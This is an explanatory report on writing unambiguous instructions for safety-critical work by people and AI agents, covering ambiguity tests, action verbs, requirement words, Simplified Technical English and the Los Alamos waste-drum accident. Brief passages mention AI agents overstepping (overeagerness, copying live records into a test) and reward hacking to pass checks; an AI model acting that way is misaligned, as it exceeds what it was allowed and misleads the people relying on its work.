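# Writing unambiguous task instructions for safety-critical work done by people and AI agents

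## What is a task specification, and when is it ambiguous?

A task specification is everything one party tells another about work it is handing over. It may be one spoken sentence, a long maintenance procedure at a nuclear site, or a few lines typed to an AI system. The delegator, who may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent, hands over the task and writes the instruction. The executor, a person or an AI agent, carries it out. In most everyday work a poor specification does little harm, because the executor can ask a question or redo the job. Those remedies are less available in safety-critical work, where the delegator is often elsewhere when the executor acts, and a mistake such as operating the wrong valve or deleting a database may be irreversible.

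Suppose a cat owner who is going away for the weekend leaves a note for a neighbour: "Please give the cats a tablet soon after they eat." The owner is the delegator, the neighbour is the executor, and the note, with anything the owner added at the door, is the specification. The owner has two cats and wants each to have half a worming tablet from the blue box in the kitchen drawer, within an hour of the evening meal. The drawer also holds a white box of tablets left over from an old illness, and both boxes have a picture of a cat on them.

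### AI agents and their harnesses

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. The software that lets it do so is its harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) says a harness must have a loop in which the model acts and receives the results, an interface to tools, some management of what text reaches the model, and controls such as limits and checks.

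Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old log files off a server. The harness sends the model the request and descriptions of the tools. The model returns a proposed command, perhaps one that lists a directory. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back, and the model proposes the next command. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or a question for the user. The harness also holds the permissions, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes as rules about what the agent may do without human confirmation, such as which commands need approval and which directories it may write to. A delete command may therefore have to wait for a person to approve it.

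Beyond its general training, an agent has only the information that the harness gives the model and what it can look up with its tools. It did not hear the owner explain about the boxes at the door. The agent's final message is also separate from the outcome of its work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

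### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

The note about the cats has three faults. "Give the cats a tablet" is ambiguous because it can mean one tablet for each cat or one between the two. The note is underspecified because it leaves out which box to use. "Soon" is vague because ten minutes after the meal is soon and the next morning is not, but nobody could say exactly where the cutoff is.

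Philosophers of language distinguish ambiguity from missing information and vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with sisters in three cities who says he will visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has one clear meaning but leaves out which sister. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Procedure writers make much the same distinctions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) warns against "the right valve", which could mean the right-hand valve or the correct one. It treats "drain the tank slowly" as a separate problem and prefers a rate of 10 gallons a minute. Writers can fix an ambiguous phrase by rewording it, a gap by adding the missing fact, and a vague word usually by giving a number.

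Research on AI agents uses the same vocabulary less consistently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from long agent tasks in a controlled way, distinguishes semantic ambiguity from underspecification. A semantically ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer. An underspecified request lacks critical information, and nobody can solve the task without getting it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language alone, and defines underspecification as a case where the request and its context together do not determine the one sequence of actions that the user intended. For example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and nothing in the context favours paying it,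 refusing it, or coming back to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, uses "task underspecification" to cover both problems and divides it into ambiguity and missingness.

This report follows Pu and colleagues in separating ambiguity from underspecification, and She and colleagues on the role of context. A text is ambiguous when it supports two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions. It is underspecified when the text and its context do not supply information the executor needs to choose the right action. The agent papers do not treat vagueness as a separate category; Pu and colleagues classify "book a reasonable flight" under missing constraints. Vagueness deserves its own category in safety work because so many instructions there concern amounts, rates and times.

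The distinction also affects whether the reader notices the fault. A neighbour who finds two boxes can see that something is missing, but one who reads "a tablet" as one each may never realise that it had another reading. Something similar seems to hold for AI agents. Pu and colleagues found that a loose phrase such as "the file" often led to confident wrong guesses, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to recognise.

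### A working test

None of these works offers a single test that a writer could hold a draft against. The one that follows is new here, though it borrows from several of them. Let R be the set of courses of action that a competent executor could reasonably take from the text and its context. Let A be the set of courses that the delegator would accept. The instruction is unambiguous for that executor when R lies inside A:

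R ⊆ A, with R not empty.

R must have at least one member, and asking the delegator what they meant does not count as one. Without these conditions, a text with too little detail for anyone to act on would pass.

For the note about the cats, R contains every combination of two doses (a whole tablet each or half a tablet each), two boxes (blue or white) and, for simplicity, two times (within the hour or two hours after the meal). Of these eight courses of action, the owner accepts only giving half a tablet each from the blue box within the hour. The other seven are outside A, so the note fails. Changing the dose in the note to "half a tablet each" leaves four courses of action in R, and three are still wrong.

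Now suppose the note reads, "Give each cat half a tablet from the blue box, within an hour of the evening meal." R is still large, because the neighbour might crush the tablet into food or give it by hand, start with either cat, and do it ten or fifty minutes after the meal. The owner is content with all of these, so R lies inside A and the note passes.

She and her colleagues set a stricter standard in their guardrail, a program that checks each tool call an agent proposes before the harness runs it. A proposed call, made up of a tool and its parameter values, passes their last check only if every other admissible call is equivalent to it. Roughly, a call is admissible when the tool suits the current subtask and the request or the history supplies evidence for the parameter values. They exempt values that the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email. In terms of sets, R must contain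 only the intended member and its equivalents. Every instruction that meets this standard also passes the subset test. The second note about the cats passes the subset test but fails this standard, unless crushing a tablet into food counts as equivalent to giving it by hand.

The stricter rule makes sense for a guardrail, which lacks information about what the user would accept. It can only check how many actions the context leaves open, and stopping when there is more than one is sensible for irreversible steps. A delegator writing an instruction knows A, or can work it out, and gains nothing by specifying which cat goes first. Each needless detail also adds reading and another chance of error.

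A specification can have only one reading and still be wrong. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 that is shortened to "find all users". The shorter version has one obvious reading, which is wrong. It fails the subset test because R lies wholly outside A, although "ambiguous" would be an odd word for the fault. The executor cannot detect this kind of error from the text, so only someone who knows what the delegator wants can find it.

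We can also estimate R for an agent with a method from the same paper, which is to give the agent the instruction several times and record where each run ends. When some runs succeed and all of them end in the same state, Pu and colleagues class the missing detail as benign, which corresponds to R inside A. When some runs succeed but the end states differ, R lies partly inside A and partly outside it. Only 15 of 233 altered office tasks fell into the benign class. A few runs can easily miss a rare reading, however, and a run may fail because the agent is bad at the task. Pu and colleagues reduce the second problem by starting from tasks on which agents had shown some competence with the full instructions.

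### One text, different executors

R depends on who is reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I ordered filet mignon" leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. Raw meat would annoy a diner in a restaurant but not a customer at a butcher's. Likewise, the original note about the cats might be good enough for a neighbour who gave them the same tablets last month.

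*A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) measured this kind of disagreement in software requirements documents. It treats ambiguity as a property of a text in relation to a group of readers, and as harmless if they all understand the text the same way. Seventeen computing professionals read the phrase "electrical characteristics and interface". Four thought "electrical" described both nouns, four thought it described only the first, and nine called the phrase ambiguous. For "security and privacy requirements", twelve of the seventeen agreed on one reading and one chose the other. The user of the method sets the threshold of agreement below which an ambiguity counts as harmful, and Yang and colleagues want a lower tolerance for ambiguity in safety-critical systems than in cookbooks. In a further set of 200 cases involving pronouns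 such as "it" and "they", more than 60% counted as harmful at a threshold of 90% agreement.

Agreement among readers is useful evidence about R, but it doesn't account for A. Thirteen readers can agree on a reading the author never intended. Conversely, two different readings do no harm if they lead to the same action.

In the U.S. Department of Energy guide, a procedure's level of detail depends on its users and the task. Writers can include less detail when users are better qualified or the task is more frequent, and more when the task is more complex or there is a greater need for everyone to do it the same way. The guide also has writers check whether the user can locate every piece of equipment the procedure names, explain in detail how to perform its general instructions, and finish without information from people or procedures it does not mention. When in doubt, the writer should assume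 the least qualified user.

For an AI agent, the executor is the model and the harness together. "Use the latest dataset" may be harmless for an agent that can list a folder of dated files. Without that tool, the same model has to guess which dataset is meant. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success and lower another's. An instruction that worked for one agent therefore needs rechecking when the model or the harness changes.

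### What an instruction has to contain

The subset test can reject a draft, but it gives little help in writing one. Seeing what dangerous industries put into their instructions can help with that. The U.S. Department of Energy guide lists eleven elements of a technical procedure. The document opens with a coversheet, a record of its revision status, a contents list and an introduction. Next come the precautions and limitations, the prerequisite actions that workers complete beforehand, and the acceptance criteria. A performance section covers the work itself, and a post-performance section covers what to do afterwards. The last two elements are the sources of the procedure's requirements and any appendixes. The department has since cancelled the guide because it judged that the standards of a professional body, the Procedure Professionals Association, adequately serve the same purpose, but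 the guide remains a detailed account of how one nuclear authority approached writing procedures.

US law sets a different list for plants that handle large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. Paragraph (f) of 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR text as of August 2026), requires written operating procedures that cover at least four things: steps for each of seven operating phases, from initial startup to restarting after an emergency shutdown; operating limits, with the consequences of exceeding them and how to correct or avoid this; safety and health considerations; and safety systems and their functions.

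The table sets these lists beside the kinds of information that the agent studies vary.

| Part | U.S. Department of Energy guide | 29 CFR 1910.119(f) | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Purpose and scope | No requirement | Goal |
| Test of completion | Acceptance criteria; results | No requirement | Part of the goal |
| Resources | Tools, parts and documents, under prerequisite actions | Quality control of raw materials; inventory levels | Inputs; context |
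| Steps | Performance and post-performance sections | Steps for each phase; correction of deviations | No separate heading |
| Hazards | Precautions and limitations | Operating limits; chemical hazards; safety systems | Partly under constraints |
| Authorisation | Approvals and notifications | Responsibility for emergency shutdown | Access and approval rules, under constraints |

The legal list has no purpose and no acceptance criterion, probably because it governs a plant that runs continuously, where operators know what normal production is for. The department's guide also covers tests and repairs, which begin, end, and can fail. Paragraph (f) barely covers authorisation because other parts of the rule do. Welding and other hot work need a separate permit that states the authorised dates and the object to be worked on, and plant changes have their own authorisation requirements. An instruction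 based on paragraph (f) alone would therefore give almost nobody permission to act. The agent studies have no heading for steps because the agent mostly chooses the method.

Coversheets, revision numbers and source requirements mainly help an organisation identify and control its documents. The other six parts are the objective, test of completion, resources, steps, hazards and authorisation, and each excludes a different kind of wrong action from R. Without an objective, an agent told to "clear old logs" may free disk space when the purpose was to remove personal data. Without a test of completion, it may stop after one folder. If the text does not identify the server and the backup location, the agent may work on the wrong machine. The order of steps matters if the agent has to copy the logs before deleting them. A hazard statement is needed if a database on the same disk depends on files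 that look like ordinary logs. Authorisation determines which directories the agent may touch, regardless of what else it finds.

Instructions for a short job don't need a paragraph on each element. The U.S. Department of Energy guide tells writers to leave out any element that a procedure does not need. For example, the neighbour's instructions for opening the kitchen drawer don't need to mention permits. A writer can omit an element when its absence adds nothing to R that the delegator would refuse.

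## How should actions, materials and targets be named?

Most lines of a procedure consist of a verb and a few nouns. "Close valve V-12" names an action and a target, and "add absorbent to the drum" also names a material. If the executor interprets one of those words differently from the delegator, the job can go wrong even when the instructions state the objective, hazards and authorisation correctly.

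### Verbs

The U.S. Department of Energy and BWXT, a contractor at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, each have a writers' manual for nuclear sites that lists recommended action verbs. *A Study of Potential Sources of Linguistic Ambiguity in Written Work Instructions* (Matzen, 2009) tested 110 words from these lists on six technicians at Sandia National Laboratories who used work instructions in their daily jobs. The technicians wrote a sentence for each word, using the first context that came to mind, and Matzen sorted the words by their meanings in those sentences.

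Thirty-two words were unambiguous, such as "adjust", "notify" and "rotate". Another 44 had several uses, but these were close in meaning or easy to tell apart by grammar. Nine had both technical meanings and everyday ones that a procedure would rarely use, such as "discharge" for firing an employee. The remaining 25 worried Matzen most, because nearly all of them had several meanings that could occur in technical work. "Doff" was instead included because only three of the six wrote a sentence with it, so the others probably didn't know the word. One technician wrote "Tear the balance prior to weighing the parts", confusing "tear" with "tare", which means to set a scale to zero.

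| Word | Technicians' uses | Meaning in the manuals | Matzen's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Remove; transparent; distinct | Move people or objects away from | Avoid it, or keep it for "transparent" |
| Close | Shut; near; "watch closely" | Let electricity flow, or stop a fluid | Write "shut"; never use it as an adjective |
| Isolate | Separate electrically; find a cause; sort items; be alone | Separate systems; shut off or remove from service | Keep it for the electrical sense |
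| Secure | Fasten; apply security rules; glue | Fasten; make tight or safe | Avoid the gluing sense |
| Follow | Come after; obey; use a procedure; go behind a leader | Comply with an instruction | Avoid the "come after" sense |

The manuals' definition of "close" can mislead in a way that did not show up in the technicians' sentences. A closed valve stops a fluid, but a closed switch lets current through, and "open" has the same problem. On an electric pump, "close the feed" could therefore mean shutting off the liquid or turning on the power. Matzen's "shut" works well for valves and lids, but "shut the breaker" may sound like "shut off the breaker". Naming the device and its final state is safer, as in "Shut suction valve V-12" or "Put breaker B-7 in the ON position."

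The manuals and their readers differ on what "isolate" means. The department uses it to mean shutting something off or taking it out of service, but none of the technicians' uses that Matzen describes has that meaning. A writer who intends the department's meaning should list the valves and breakers to operate.

Six people are very few for such a study. If 10% of technicians would think first of some other meaning, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six will. The study would need 29 technicians for a 95% chance of finding that meaning. Even when all six agree on a word, the result is statistically compatible with more than a third of technicians thinking of something else. Matzen calls the study preliminary and expects that a larger survey would find more meanings for some of the "unambiguous" words.

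The list already shows signs of this. "Evacuate" counts as unambiguous, but it can mean getting people out of a building or pumping the air out of a chamber. "Sample" passed because all the technicians used it as a noun, but the department's guide recommends it as a verb. "Ensure" and "verify" also passed, but BWXT's manual distinguishes between them. A worker told to "ensure" that a valve is shut is allowed to shut it, while a worker told to "verify" that it is shut is only allowed to look. Asking people to use the words in a sentence can't reveal whether they know that rule. If the rule matters, the instruction should state it: "Check that valve V-12 is shut. If it is open, do not touch it; call the shift supervisor."

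The survey also presented the words without context, which would usually show whether "bleed" refers to a brake line or a finger. Matzen responds that readers can keep a wrong first reading even after the context corrects it. In an experiment she cites, most readers of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up" said that Anna was dressing the baby, although grammatically she was dressing herself. The study is therefore most useful as a list of words to check. It does not estimate how often each one causes an error.

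### Pronouns, units, "and" and "not", and times

A clear verb isn't enough if the target is uncertain. In "Disconnect the pump from the tank and drain it", "it" could mean the pump or the tank. A clearer version names the equipment each time: "Disconnect pump P-2 from tank T-4. Drain pump P-2. Leave the liquid in tank T-4." This repetition is right for a procedure, even though it would look clumsy in an essay.

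"The old one" is worse than a pronoun because its meaning can change during the job. In the instruction "Copy the orders database to the new server and delete the old one," the old one might be the database or the whole server, and an AI agent with permission to delete both cannot tell which from the wording. If the copying fails partway and someone restarts it, there may also be two copies older than the newest. The repaired version uses names that stay the same: "Copy database 'orders' from server db-03 to server db-07. When every table has the same number of rows on both servers, delete database 'orders' from db-03. Do not delete anything else on db-03."

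Identifiers are easy to mistype, and V-12 can become V-21. For a dangerous step, it helps to add a second detail that the executor can check, such as "valve V-12, on the east wall above the blue pump". If the label and the location disagree, the executor then has a reason to stop.

A number that looks precise can still be read in two ways if its unit is incomplete. "Drain the tank at 10 gallons a minute" is much better than "slowly", but 10 US gallons are 37.9 litres and 10 imperial gallons are 45.5. Ambiguity about pressure is more dangerous. One of Matzen's technicians wrote "Set the control to 22 PSI" without specifying whether the pressure was absolute or relative to the surrounding air. In "Open the hatch when the pressure is below 15 psi", the limit is roughly atmospheric pressure if the figure is absolute, but about twice that if it is relative. A corrected instruction would be "Open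 the hatch only when gauge G-4 reads 0 psi (gauge pressure)."

"And", "or" and "not" cause trouble because English has no brackets to show which words they group. "Shut V-1 and V-2 or V-3" can mean either of these:

(V-1 and V-2) or V-3

V-1 and (V-2 or V-3)

The two readings give the same result for six of the eight possible combinations of open and shut valves. They differ on the two where V-3 is shut and V-1 is open, so an executor who leaves V-1 open may still have followed the text. Splitting the sentence fixes this: "Shut V-1. Then shut either V-2 or V-3."

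Prohibitions need the same care. "Do not delete logs that are open and under 30 days old" might protect all open logs and all recent ones, or only logs that are both. The second reading would allow a 40-day-old log to be deleted while it is still open. It is clearer to write "Do not delete a log if a program has it open. Do not delete a log if it is under 30 days old." Similarly, "Do not restart the pump because the alarm has stopped" may forbid a restart or only mean that a silent alarm is not enough reason for one. The writer could instead put "The alarm may stop while the fault remains. Restart the pump only after the shift supervisor has approved it."

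The meaning of a relative time depends on when someone reads it. A night shift may read a note about "tomorrow" after midnight, and an agent may run a scheduled request days after its author typed it. "Delete last week's backups" could become "Delete the backups created from 00:00 UTC on Monday 23 November 2026 up to, but not including, 00:00 UTC on Monday 30 November 2026." The words "up to, but not including" make clear that a backup created exactly at the end time is not covered by the instruction. For a job that repeats every week, the writer has to give the rule for calculating the dates instead.

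### "Should", "must" and the internet's requirement words

"The operator should test the air in tank T-4 before entry" could be an order or advice. "Should" can also express an expectation, as in "the gauge should read zero", which may be a prediction or a condition for continuing. Clearer versions are "The operator must test the air in tank T-4 before entry" and "Do not open the hatch unless gauge G-4 reads zero."

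Engineers who write internet standards have a fixed vocabulary for marking which parts are compulsory. They need it because their programs have to work with programs written by strangers who have only the text to go on. Scott Bradner defined these requirement words in 1997 in RFC 2119, one of the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards.

| Words | Meaning |
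|---|---|
| MUST, REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement |
| MUST NOT, SHALL NOT | An absolute prohibition |
| SHOULD, RECOMMENDED | Do this, unless there is a valid reason not to in the particular case and you have understood and weighed the consequences |
| SHOULD NOT, NOT RECOMMENDED | Do not do this, with the same allowance for exceptions |
| MAY, OPTIONAL | Free choice |

Writers adopt these meanings by including a standard sentence near the beginning of a document. Bradner asked them to use the words sparingly, where programs would otherwise fail to work together or might do harm. He also asked them not to use the words to impose a favourite method when another would work.

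RFC 2119 noted that its key words were often in capitals but left unclear whether a lower-case "should" also had the special meaning. Barry Leiba resolved this in RFC 8174 in 2017 by specifying that the words have their defined meanings only in capitals and their ordinary English meanings in lower case. He also made clear that a sentence can state a requirement without using any of them.

The scheme works well for other instructions with a few adjustments. The executor needs to receive the definitions with the text, whether on the first page of a manual or in the same message to an agent. A writer can use MUST and drop the other two words that mean the same thing. Direct commands such as "Shut valve V-12" need no requirement word.

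SHOULD is awkward in safety-critical work because the executor has to weigh consequences that only the delegator may know about. A database administrator told that backups SHOULD run at night might wrongly guess that the reason is daytime traffic. If the delegator knows the acceptable exceptions, it is better to list them: "Run the backup between 01:00 and 04:00. You MAY run it at another time if the website is already offline."

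### Simplified Technical English

RFC 2119 defines about a dozen words and phrases. ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English applies the same idea to nearly the whole vocabulary of a maintenance manual. It is a controlled language, meaning English with a restricted dictionary and grammar. According to its owner, the European aerospace and defence industry association ASD, it began with a request from airlines in the late 1970s. About 80% of those airlines came from countries where English was not the main language, and their mechanics had to work from English manuals. A commercial aviation specification for technical publications made Simplified Technical English a requirement in 1986.

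The dictionary has about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. It also lists about 1,200 unapproved words, with suggested replacements. Where English has several words for the same thing, ASD selects one. Because 900 words are too few to describe an aircraft engine, companies may add technical nouns and verbs from their own field, subject to rules about which kinds of term qualify.

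The dictionary comes with 53 writing rules. An instruction may have at most 20 words and a descriptive sentence at most 25. TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English* gives an example of the restrictions on tense: "We received the technical reports" is acceptable, but "We have received the technical reports" is not. The current version, Issue 9, came out on 15 January 2025. It added no rules, but according to Zambrini's *ASD-STE100 Issue 9*, its maintainers refined 31 existing rules and updated 555 dictionary entries. They also changed its name from "specification" to "standard" because railway, medical and energy companies now use it too.

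A manual might contain this line: "Following isolation, the line should be cleared and the cover, which is close to the flange, secured before the system is returned to service." It has 24 words, including "should" and forms of six of the 25 words that worried Matzen most. A rewrite in the style of the standard might be: "Shut valves V-12 and V-13. Drain all the liquid from line L-3. Attach cover C-3 to the flange with four bolts. Then open valves V-12 and V-13." The original doesn't specify the valves or the number of bolts, so someone had to find these out, which may be as valuable as the simpler wording.

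One limit of such vocabularies is that they can define the same word differently. In Simplified Technical English, as TechScribe explains, "follow" means only "come after", so a writer has to put "obey the safety instructions". In the nuclear manuals, it means "comply with an instruction", and Matzen advises against using it to mean "come after". Either choice works inside one organisation, but a contractor who moves between an airline and a nuclear site will meet both. That is a good reason to write "obey" and "after" instead of "follow".

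An instruction can also follow the writing rules and still be wrong. A company could easily add "organic absorbent" to its list of technical nouns, and "Add the organic absorbent to the waste" is a short, clear sentence, but a similar instruction preceded one of the most expensive accidents in American nuclear waste disposal.

### The Los Alamos waste drums

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had a large stock of waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, mostly clothing, tools, rags and soil. In January 2012 the Department of Energy agreed with the state to send 3,706 cubic metres of it to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an underground repository in salt, by the end of June 2014. Some drums held nitrate salts and acidic liquid, which workers repackaged with an absorbent. The choice of absorbent mattered because nitrates are oxidisers, which can react violently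 with carbon-based material.

Workers had previously used a carbon-based polymer as the absorbent, although the written procedure did not mention it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Remediation of Selected Transuranic Waste Drums at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2014) reports that a member of the laboratory's Difficult Waste Team said the laboratory had received notice in 2012 to stop using the polymer with nitrate salts, because of the danger of mixing organic materials with nitrates. The laboratory could not produce a document giving this reason, only a March 2012 email that put work on the salts on hold.

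In May 2012 the Difficult Waste Team listed "Kitty Litter/Zeolite clay" as an acceptable absorbent in a technical paper. Ordinary cat litter is clay and zeolite is a mineral, so neither would act as fuel. In July the laboratory decided to revise its procedure to match the paper, and the decision document also named kitty litter and zeolite. But the August revision called for "an organic absorbent (Kitty Litter/Zeolite)".

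People disagree about how the word "organic" got into the procedure. An official of EnergySolutions, the subcontractor that repackaged the waste, told the inspectors that the Difficult Waste Team had verbally approved "organic" kitty litter at a meeting. The team's official replied that he had not used the word and did not believe anyone else had. The procedure writer said he had received neither the technical paper nor the decision document. He had worked from handwritten notes that called for an organic absorbent. The word was in those notes before he typed the revision, so the error is unlikely to have been a typo, although Gizmodo described it as one.

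Several groups then reviewed the text, including industrial hygiene, quality assurance, engineering and radiation protection, but the line stayed in. The laboratory had not required a specialist to check the change for chemical reactivity, and the environmental reviewers were checking compliance with permits. One official said the signature page often came already filled in with the standard list of departments, which may be why nobody asked whether this change needed a chemist. In September 2012 the revision also went to the Central Characterization Project, which certified waste for WIPP. The project repeatedly called the absorbent "kitty litter (clay)" in its own documents, but it raised no concern, and its agreement with the laboratory did not require it to reply.

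In October 2012 workers began using SwheatScoop, a cat litter made from wheat. On 4 December 2013 they packed Drum 68660. According to *Small-Scale Experiments.10-gallon drum experiment summary*, they drained the free liquid from an older drum, neutralised it and soaked it up with the wheat litter. They mixed more of the litter with the salts, which were still moist and acidic. The drum reached WIPP on 29 January 2014 and was placed underground two days later. It burst on 14 February, and the release contaminated 21 people with low levels of radioactivity and closed WIPP, then the country's only deep repository for this kind of waste.

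Investigators established the source more firmly than the exact mechanism. The Department of Energy's Technical Assessment Team concluded in *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015) that the contents of Drum 68660 were chemically incompatible and that reactions inside it caused the breach. *WIPP Release Technical Assistance Team Unable to Determine Cause With ‘Absolute Certainty’* (Nartker and Fletcher, 2015) reported that the team could not determine the cause with "absolute certainty". Hobbs, Britt and colleagues later argued in *Thermal runaway of nitric acid-soaked kitty litter in transuranic waste* that the root cause of ignition was a restricted vent on the drum. They wrote only that confusion between "organic" and "inorganic" may have contributed to the choice of litter. The vent could explain why this drum burst when hundreds of others with nitrate salts did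 not, but the litter was still a hazard because the reaction needed fuel.

The Accident Investigation Board put more weight on the laboratory's management. According to World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators*, the board found that using the word "organic" and omitting "clay" both departed from the recommendations, and that suitable hazard controls and a rigorous review would have prevented the release.

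The procedure had other weak points besides the absorbent. In March 2013 the laboratory added a step to neutralise liquids but did not state which neutraliser to use. From September workers used a product whose ingredients, including triethanolamine, were incompatible with oxidisers. The product's safety data sheet listed no incompatible materials, but it included an instruction to read the sheets for the other chemicals involved. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the incompatibility when it looked up the ingredients. Nobody at the laboratory had made that check, although it was compulsory. The procedure also used the term "corrosive waste" without defining it or stating what workers should do when they found some. Under the laboratory's environmental permit, work should have stopped for some of that waste.

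### Which parts were ambiguous and which were wrong?

"Organic absorbent" by itself was wrong rather than ambiguous. A chemist takes "organic" to mean carbon-based and a shopper may take it to mean natural, but wheat litter fits both descriptions. Every reasonable reading led to a material that the Difficult Waste Team would have rejected, so in the subset test R lay wholly outside A. Better phrasing could not have fixed this, and neither could a stronger requirement word, since the line already begins with "ENSURE" in capitals in the version Gizmodo quotes.

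The full line contradicted itself, because zeolite is not organic. A worker who gave more weight to "organic" would choose wheat litter, which was dangerous, while one who gave more weight to "Zeolite" would choose the mineral, which was safe. The contradiction gave reviewers a chance to catch the mistake, but only if they knew what zeolite was.

The phrase in the original technical paper was also ambiguous. The slash in "Kitty Litter/Zeolite clay" might mean "kitty litter, in other words zeolite clay" or "kitty litter or zeolite clay". On the second reading, any cat litter could qualify, including litter made from wheat. The team presumably thought of litter as clay, as most people would, so the phrase probably seemed exact to them.

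The other two faults were mainly omissions. The neutralising step left out the product and, as the inspectors' recommendations imply, the level to aim for. "Corrosive waste" needed a measurable definition. US hazardous-waste rules, for example, class watery liquids as corrosive if their pH is 2 or below, or 12.5 or above. The procedure also left out what to do when a drum met the definition.

### A rule for resources

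The case suggests that a line about a critical material should contain four things: the item, the property that matters, the reason, and what may not take its place. For the drums, it might have looked like this (an illustration, not a procedure for treating real waste):

> Add zeolite clay, stock number 4471, to the waste. The absorbent must be a mineral and contain no carbon-based material. The waste contains nitrate salts, which can react with carbon-based material and burst the drum. Do not substitute any absorbent made from plants, paper or polymer, including wheat cat litter. If stock number 4471 is not available, stop and call the waste chemist.

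The stock number identifies what the buyer should order. The person opening the bag can check its label against the property named in the instruction, and a chemist could use that property to judge a replacement if the supplier discontinued the product. "Mineral" is a better word for the property than "inorganic", because the "in" is easy to lose in handwritten notes, which leaves "organic".

The reason would have helped the procedure writer, long before the text reached the workers, because he was himself following an incomplete specification. If his notes had included "because organic material can react with the nitrates", he would have had grounds to question "organic absorbent" in the same notes, and so would a reviewer who knew no chemistry. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General recommended giving writers the specialists' documents and telling both writers and reviewers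 why a change is being made.

The ban on substitutes applies when the right product has run out and something similar is available. No list of forbidden products can be complete, so the listed products should serve only as examples of the stated property. Otherwise a worker might conclude that maize litter is fine because only wheat litter is listed.

The full form takes five sentences where the original took one, and a procedure that described every bolt and rag this way would be unreadable. The extra length is justified when a plausible substitute could cause harm, but the rags need only a name.

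An AI agent's resources are more often files, accounts and software than chemicals, but the same four parts apply. "Test the new billing program on the customer data" leaves the agent to pick a database. A fuller instruction would be, "Use database 'billing-test', which contains invented customers. The program sends a real email to every address it finds. Do not use 'billing-live' or any copy of it. If 'billing-test' is empty or unavailable, stop and report the problem." Without the sentence about emails, an agent that found the test database empty might copy in a few live records to finish the test.

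## How should the objective and the test of completion be stated?

An instruction can name every valve and file correctly and still leave the executor unsure what result the delegator wants. Suppose an alarm on a factory compressor sounds when the cooling water flow falls below 40 litres a minute. It has sounded three times this week, and the shift supervisor tells a technician to "fix the alarm".

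The technician could find that a clogged strainer is blocking the water, report it, and leave the rest to the supervisor. They could also propose a larger strainer and wait for approval, or shut down the compressor and replace the strainer at once. "Fix" can therefore mean diagnosing the problem, proposing a change or making the change, and only the last one stops production. A technician who thinks the alarm itself is faulty may adjust it so that it sounds less often.

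An AI agent faces the same choice when a monitoring program reports that a website is slow. It can explain the cause, draft new code, or install the code on the live site. Agents that do too much seem to be a common complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, putting 43.4% under "overeagerness" and 6.0% under "reward hacking" (cheating to pass a check without doing the task properly). Nobody has verified the reports, and users may post less often about an agent that stopped too early.

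The supervisor can settle the question with a few more words, such as "Find out why the alarm sounds and tell me. Do not change anything yet." If the supervisor already knows the cause, the instruction could be "Replace the strainer today. You may stop the compressor for up to an hour."

### Purpose, end state and acceptance criterion

The purpose is the reason for the work, which here is to keep the compressor from overheating. The end state is how things should be when the work is over: a new strainer in place, the compressor running, and the alarm still set to sound below 40 litres a minute. The acceptance criterion is the observation used to decide whether the work succeeded, such as a flow reading within a stated range.

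A task can meet its purpose, end state or completion criterion without meeting the other two. A technician can replace the strainer (end state) when the fault is a failing pump, so the compressor still overheats. The flow can also read correctly for ten minutes (criterion) and then drop. Stating the purpose helps the person or agent doing the task notice such cases, which is partly why military orders include a "commander's intent".

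### What a usable criterion contains

According to the U.S. Department of Energy guide, a criterion can be qualitative (a given event does or does not happen) or a value or range. Under the guide, a numerical criterion should include the target value and, where the technical basis supplies one, the allowable range, as in "290 psig (285 to 295)".

Giving both a target and an acceptable range makes errors easier to catch. The guide's sample procedure, for welding plugs into reservoirs, calls for a force of 1,000 pounds with an "acceptable range of 9950 lbf - 1050 lbf". The target shows that 9950 must be a typo for 950, and a table later in the procedure confirms it.

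The sample procedure is better on what to do when a check fails. If the "Flow Normal" light is off, the welder rotates the water filters and looks again. If the light is still off, the welder stops and contacts the supervisor. The welder gets one attempt to fix the problem before the supervisor decides what to do. Without such a limit, an executor can keep repeating a test until it happens to pass.

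A usable criterion has six parts, shown here for the compressor.

| Part | Compressor example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Cooling-water flow through compressor C-1 at full load | The technician only checks that the alarm is silent |
| Instrument or command | Flow meter F-3 | The technician picks whichever gauge looks better |
| Acceptable range | 50 litres a minute (45 to 55) | "Normal flow" means different things to different people |
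| Duration | Five hours, with a reading every 30 minutes; the last reading at most 2 litres a minute below the first | A slow decline passes |
| Judge | The shift supervisor, from the written readings | The technician approves their own work |
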